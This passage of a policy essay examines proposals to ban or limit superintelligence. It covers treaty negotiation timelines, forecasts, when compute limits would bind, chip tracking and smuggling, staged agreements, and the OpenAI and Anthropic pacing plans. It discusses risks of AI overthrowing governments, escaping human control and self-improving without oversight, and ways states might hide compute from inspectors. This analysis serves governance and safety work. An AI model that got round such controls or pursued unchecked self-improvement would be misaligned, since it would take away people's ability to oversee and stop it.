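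The partial test ban came quickly because each side could detect the other's tests in the air, under water and in space from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. A ban on superintelligence alone is narrower than a general pause, but it needs at least as much inspection. Governments might start negotiating sooner because the aim is narrow, but they would still have to agree on inspection, the issue that held up the test ban for almost five years.

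### How long forecasters think there is

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such AI is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

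In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. He changed his mind because AI has been solving well-defined problems in mathematics by persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems.

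Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He still gives a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion in the next three years will compress ten years of progress into six months.

If talks began in January 2027 and went at START's pace, states would sign a treaty in early 2036 and it would take effect in mid-2039. That is slightly before Erdil's median date, so even if he is right, the treaty would have nearly a 50% chance of coming too late. By the AI Futures Project's forecast, it would almost certainly be too late.

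These dates move a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed their forecasts, but in November the group brought them forward sharply. The November methods also give different dates. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff puts AI that can replace the best researchers in mid-2028, while the group's main model, adjusted to match METR's findings, has a median of February 2027. A government shouldn't plan around any one of these dates, but for nearly all of them, negotiations as long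 as START's would risk finishing too late.

### When a limit starts to bind

A signed limit has no direct effect until someone wants to exceed it. If the limit is m times the compute of the largest run so far, and training compute grows c-fold a year, the limit first binds after

t = log(m) / log(c) years.

With m = 10 and c = 4.5, that is about 1.5 years. Methods improve in the meantime. If they become g times as efficient each year, developers reach the capability that a run at the limit would produce with today's methods after

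t = log(m) / log(c × g) years,

which is about 0.9 years if g is 3. For almost eight months, developers would have AI as capable as the limit was meant to allow at most, and would still be free to train larger models.

More recent growth rates change these results considerably. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to slow. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train suggests that growth has already slowed at some companies. In the table, the limit is still ten times the largest run.

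| Growth in training compute | Efficiency gain per year | Limit first binds after | Equivalent capability arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| None | 3-fold | Never | 2.1 years |
| None | 10-fold | Never | 1 year |

Slower growth in compute makes a high limit less useful, because developers then make more of their progress without approaching it. In March 2025, for example, Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Grok 3. If compute had grown fivefold a year, runs would have reached the cap within six months. The first run that outsiders expect to exceed it is one that Anthropic has planned for January 2027, 22 months after the proposal. The cap would probably not have stopped any run in those 22 months, during which AI went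 from struggling with research mathematics to proving the Unique Games Conjecture.

A limit meant to stop only superintelligence should bind shortly before superintelligence and no earlier, so that it leaves everything else alone. But the timing is delicate. Suppose that the largest training run today uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 5 × 10^27, and superintelligence would take 5 × 10^28 with today's methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, superintelligence would arrive after 20 months without a limit. The limit would bind after 17 months, three months earlier. However, methods would keep improving, and after 25 months a run within the limit would be enough for superintelligence, so the limit would delay it by five months.

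If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, superintelligence arrives after 14 months, three months before the limit would have stopped anyone. A limit set at the size of today's largest run would do much better, holding for 50 months at the threefold rate and 24 months at the tenfold rate, but it would stop every larger run from the first day.

The best defense of a high limit is that states can use the time before it binds. A limit far above current training runs would barely affect companies at first, so governments might accept it early, along with the reporting duties, chip register and inspectors that come with it. If they later saw signs of danger, they could lower the limit in the existing treaty instead of negotiating a new one. This seems right if the treaty lets them lower the limit quickly and they do the preparatory work. The chip register in MIRI's draft would take two years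 to complete, and at the fivefold rate, companies would reach a limit of ten times the frontier sooner than that.

### What waiting does to enforcement

Scher and colleagues argue that a later agreement would be harder to verify because more chips, more dangerous models and possibly secret sites would already exist.

Inspectors would register the largest clusters first. On the day the agreement took effect, they would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would spend the rest of the two years finding clusters of 16 to 100. Since most chips are in a few large sites, starting with the largest clusters would cover most of the world's computing capacity almost at once.

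Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from chips that inspectors miss depends more on their absolute number than on their share of the total. The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. After three years at that rate, a government hiding 1% of the chips would have about 18 times as much hidden capacity as one hiding 1% today. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips would be almost 500 times as useful for training. At that rate of improvement, a rule for clusters of 16 H100s would also have to cover clusters of five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection.

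A chip register based on official sales could leave out many smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If one project gathered them all and ran them at 40% of rated speed, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 15 days to five months. This is a worst case, since the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers.

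A trend in the other direction could make most of the world's computing capacity easier to monitor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects these two companies to outbid everyone else for chips. But their buying is part of a boom in which he expects AI investment to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and even a small share of that would buy others a great many chips.

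Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run sites probably didn't exist when they wrote, but that governments may build them once they see how valuable superintelligence could be. Such sites are hard to hide. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, and the transmission lines are visible in satellite images. A government could bury the lines, though the digging would probably be visible too, or put the chips in an aluminium smelter that already uses a lot of power. Either would take time, and long public negotiations would give governments that time. States could reduce this risk by starting to track chips before they negotiate.

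Trained models are the hardest to recover. The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a copy fits on a portable drive. If someone has already trained a model that can automate AI research when the limit takes effect, states will also have to control its use. Keeping the model inside one company may not help much. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained such a model soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the parameters.

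### The costs of an early limit

This doesn't prove that states should impose a strict limit now, because a limit that restricts training early has drawbacks from the start. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil thought it was too early to pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, argues that pauses don't give people the most time when AI capabilities are most critical. It proposes adjustable restrictions on research compute and a tax on deploying systems above a certain capability.

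Carlsmith weighs the deaths that would occur during a delay against the reduction in AI risk it would bring. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today only if that year of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term survival, a reduction of more than about 0.1 percentage points would be enough, because he puts the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at about 0.1%.

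Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and the first year of research cuts it to 18%. That year easily passes both tests. If a later year cuts it by only half a percentage point, that year fails the first test but passes the second. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay are probably worth it, and perhaps many more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, would usually stop after a few years at most. Both discuss delaying superintelligence once developers are close to it. An early limit also holds back ordinary AI before then, when the added research may be less useful.

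An early limit may also use the wrong measure. A treaty written in 2023 would have had inspectors count training compute, which has since become a poor guide to which models are strongest. The parties might then have struggled to agree on a replacement. Carlsmith adds that a badly designed limit could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

### Adopting the agreement in stages

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its full agreement in one step. Scher and colleagues describe six stages as an illustration rather than a recommendation.

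In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would begin tracking chips and developing ways to verify each other's claims. The second stage would add secure lines between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two countries would negotiate the limits and hold trial inspections of each other. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. In the fifth, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth, it would be introduced carefully.

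Each early stage is useful even if the next one never happens, and negotiators would know which inspections work before relying on them. But nothing would limit training until the fourth stage. If each of the first three took a year and the process began in January 2027, the limit would start in 2030. That is probably early enough if Erdil's median is right, but too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028.

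The stages need not take that long. MIRI observes that states often lack the political will for a policy until they suddenly have it, and that a crisis or near miss could bring rapid action, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban. But a near miss with AI might leave dangerous models in circulation, whereas the missile crisis left both sides with the same weapons they had before.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

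Carlsmith proposes "building the brakes", which means making the world able to stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that it must. This doesn't require stopping now, but preparation would have to begin before there is proof.

He is more hopeful about agreement than people who see AI as an arms race that every country must join. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, but one that expects restraint has a good reason to hold back, since rushing would raise the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points. The outcome could therefore depend on what each country expects of the other, and leaders who assume that the other side will cheat can lead it to do so.

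How well this works depends on what each government fears. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, its own victory at 100, and the outcome of mutual restraint at halfway between its own victory and its rival's. Restraint is then the better choice only if the government values its rival's victory at more than about 11. A government that sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction would still rush, as would one that doesn't believe in the danger.

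Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He is much less confident about the decades MIRI has in mind, because research on methods is so hard to monitor. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they would catch up in one year and two years. A pause would probably also slow research on methods, which would lengthen these times.

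He also worries about how the limit would be relaxed. Before the coalition allowed an American company to train a stronger model, Chinese officials would want evidence that it was safe, and much of that evidence would reveal how the company trains its models. Any secret Chinese project could then use the same methods. If the United States refused to share the evidence, the coalition could only keep all stronger models on hold or approve models it hadn't properly examined. Governments could start working on this problem, as on the chip register, long before any limit restricts training.

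## What AI companies say about building superintelligence

An international limit would have to restrain companies whose leaders have publicly said they want to build superintelligence, or something very like it. They use the word differently, and few of their definitions would help an inspector enforce the limit.

| Company | Date | What its leaders or researchers said |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | It would build AI to understand the universe |
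| Google DeepMind | November 2023 | Its researchers defined superintelligence as general AI that outperforms every human |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | A safe superintelligence would be its only product |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It expected "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Meta | July 2025 | It would offer everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals |
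| Microsoft | November 2025 | It would build a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people and stays within limits |
| OpenAI | 2026 | It was preparing for AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them |

### How the aims have changed

OpenAI's 2018 charter mentioned only AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it a superintelligence research company before anything else. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

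OpenAI's newer wording, quoted in an article reposted on europe.pub, sets a higher bar than the *Statement on Superintelligence* because it compares AI systems with people who use AI. A system that beat every unaided expert in physics and other fields, but only equaled experts using last year's best model, would meet the Statement's description but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's bar also rises as AI assistants improve, so a system could count as superintelligent one year and not the next.

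Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, originally planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He described his goal as a system that could learn any job, as a very bright teenager could, rather than one that already knew them all. Such a system might appear harmless if it were tested only on the skills it had when training ended.

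Microsoft's superintelligence effort has a narrower aim than its name suggests. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads it, gave expert medical diagnosis as an example and rejected unlimited systems with a high degree of autonomy. Mark Zuckerberg described who would use Meta's personal superintelligence and what for, but didn't specify how capable it would be.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to both AGI and superintelligence. He imagines millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that this might be only a year or two away. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do the work of 42 million employees. This would be superintelligence under any definition that counts the copies as one system.

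Elon Musk has changed position more than once. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, announced xAI four months later, and predicted in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030. In September he responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

### What a prohibition would end

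A ban that covered only superintelligence would take away Safe Superintelligence's reason to exist. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. The other companies already sell AI and could continue to do so under such a ban.

It is unclear how much AI companies would lose from a ban on superintelligence. Karpf mentions that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. AI would have to do a large share of all paid work to earn anything like that, but human-level AI could do most of that work. A ban that allowed AI just short of superintelligence might therefore leave companies much of this market. Investors would notice that a compute limit with a wide safety margin would take away far more of it.

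Company statements could also become evidence in court. The British bill would punish intentionally developing superintelligence with up to life in prison, and a mission statement that names superintelligence as the goal would be very clear evidence of intent. But the bill defines superintelligence by its ability to overcome the state, so using the word would not be enough to convict anyone. The bill might therefore allow Microsoft's medical system despite its name and prohibit Anthropic's "country of geniuses" even though that phrase doesn't include the word "superintelligence."

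In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The bill would make intentionally pursuing automated AI research an offence in itself. Companies would presumably rewrite such goals as soon as a law like this looked likely to pass, and their public statements would then be much less useful as evidence in court.

A limit on training compute would apply whatever a company intended to build, but companies' aims would still affect how long the limit lasted. Several of the world's richest companies would be trying to get as close as possible to the superintelligence it was meant to prevent.

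### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans within hours of each other. In the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, in a passage quoted by Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to justify building such a system.

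The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman leave out most of what would make their proposal a rule. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they also don't mention government involvement, although Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

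In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority to inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They wanted it to concentrate on superintelligence and not "water down the focus" by regulating much weaker technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Campaigners now have a similarly narrow aim, but they want to forbid superintelligence, while the three men wanted to supervise it. The three thought that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

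A limit defined relative to people could also rise without anyone voting to relax it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided people score 100 on some scale, the best AI scores 150, and using an AI gives people 60% of its advantage over unaided people. People who use the best AI then score 130. If the limit is always 1.5 times the score of people who use the best AI, developers are allowed to build an AI that scores 195. People who use the new AI score 157, which raises the limit to about 236. If the process continued, the limit would approach 600. Altman and Brockman don't propose this formula, and they could avoid the problem by comparing AI with unaided people. But OpenAI's definition of superintelligence compares AI with people who are assisted by AI.

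### Amodei's plan for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the rules written into law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, as well as any training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for a power to block dangerous deployments. Extending that power to training is a large change, because a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had used it.

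He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait considerably. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which Anthropic's Kaplan also wants to avoid.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have helped. Researchers can continue with older models while they wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by

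w × (1 − 1/s) days.

With a 14-day wait, the delay is about three days if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, seven days if it doubles the speed, and almost 13 if it makes research ten times as fast. So the rule causes the longest delay when self-improvement is fastest, which is when a limit on training compute is weakest. The rule also doesn't loosen as training methods improve.

But a waiting period only slows the loop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that applying a 60–90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI as good as the best human researchers by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

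Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps to it. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

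Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The security work is a real benefit, but the postponement does very little to delay dangerous AI, because research continues in the meantime and the eventual training run can use whatever the researchers find. Lifland estimates the delay to dangerous AI at two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

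### The plans compared with a prohibition

| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | States would have to impose the ban; scientists and the public would have to support lifting it | Companies agree on limits; society decides how far AI may eventually exceed people | Legislators and a government agency |
| What triggers a stop | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | Reaching a threshold without sufficient safeguards | A finding of unacceptable risk; also a temporary wait after each much stronger model |
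| Is superintelligence still the destination? | Only if it becomes safe and the public wants it | Yes, within limits that can loosen | Yes, if "powerful AI" counts |

Amodei's plan comes closest to a prohibition in its legal powers, because a government that could block training and extend the waiting period could stop superintelligence without passing another law. But the plan lets developers proceed by default, unless the government finds the risk unacceptable, whereas the Statement bars them from proceeding until there is broad agreement that doing so is safe. When nobody can tell how close a model is to superintelligence, the default will often decide whether developers may proceed.

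Altman and Brockman put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Statement does. But without an outside judge, a company could end up deciding for itself whether it has met that burden.

Neither plan relies on a training compute limit. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development, which avoids arguments over whether a particular model is safe. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to international agreement. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's September plan did include coordination with China and continued export controls on chips.

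### Dissent inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is much closer to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes than to a ban, and someone who wants superintelligence to be built eventually could sign it. By September, the heads of the four biggest AI companies had also endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

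Some employees of AI companies want stricter limits than their employers do. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, which could make much of their own work criminal. In November the reporter Madison Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about unease at the leading companies. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought this could be fixed, but others thought companies should stop training new models altogether.

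This is useful evidence because the dissenters have seen models that outsiders haven't, and many of them would lose money if development stopped. But it doesn't show how common their view is. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the July letter shows only that more than a thousand employees supported a fairly mild request.

### The charge of regulatory capture

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is that the leading AI companies want rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't.

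Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of requiring official approval. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability works well for ordinary products because injured customers can sue. It would be a weak deterrent against the loss of human control, because afterwards there might be no working court or solvent defendant.

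Critics who want strong regulation distrust the companies too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to claim that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

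The charge has some merit, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income. But Anthropic's June framework (2026) covers only very large developers, using thresholds for revenue and spending. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability and wants states to be free in most areas to go further than a federal law. Both positions would cost Anthropic money. A waiting period might even hurt the leader most if a rival that was only catching up with existing models didn't have to wait, a question the draft would have to settle.

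A strict compute limit could protect the leading companies far better than Amodei's plan. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for instance, OpenAI could keep selling Astra while nobody else could legally train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. If the companies mainly wanted protection from competitors, they would have a reason to ask for such a limit, but so far they haven't asked for one. Perhaps they expect to gain more from growth than from a protected market.

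### The companies' case against a ban

Amodei has made the fullest case for building AI. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei argues that refusing to build the technology would either deprive humanity of such benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

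As with Castro's similar objection, a ban on superintelligence alone would do patients little harm if less capable AI could cure most diseases. If the cures need Amodei's "country of geniuses", a ban would delay them, because it is meant to prevent AI that capable. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer probably varies by disease.

His argument about authoritarian governments, like Lord Markham's about North Korea, is stronger against a one-sided pause than against an enforceable international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it. This is risky if the talks take a long time, since the United States would give up part of its lead before it had a deal.

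The companies' experience is an argument for binding rules. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is a sacrifice, no company can be expected to hold back for years unless its competitors have to do the same.

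In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its example encourages others to do the same. Amodei answers such criticism by arguing that responsible practices spread from the leading company to its rivals, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Altman and Brockman likewise write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Each company would decide for itself whether that point had come.
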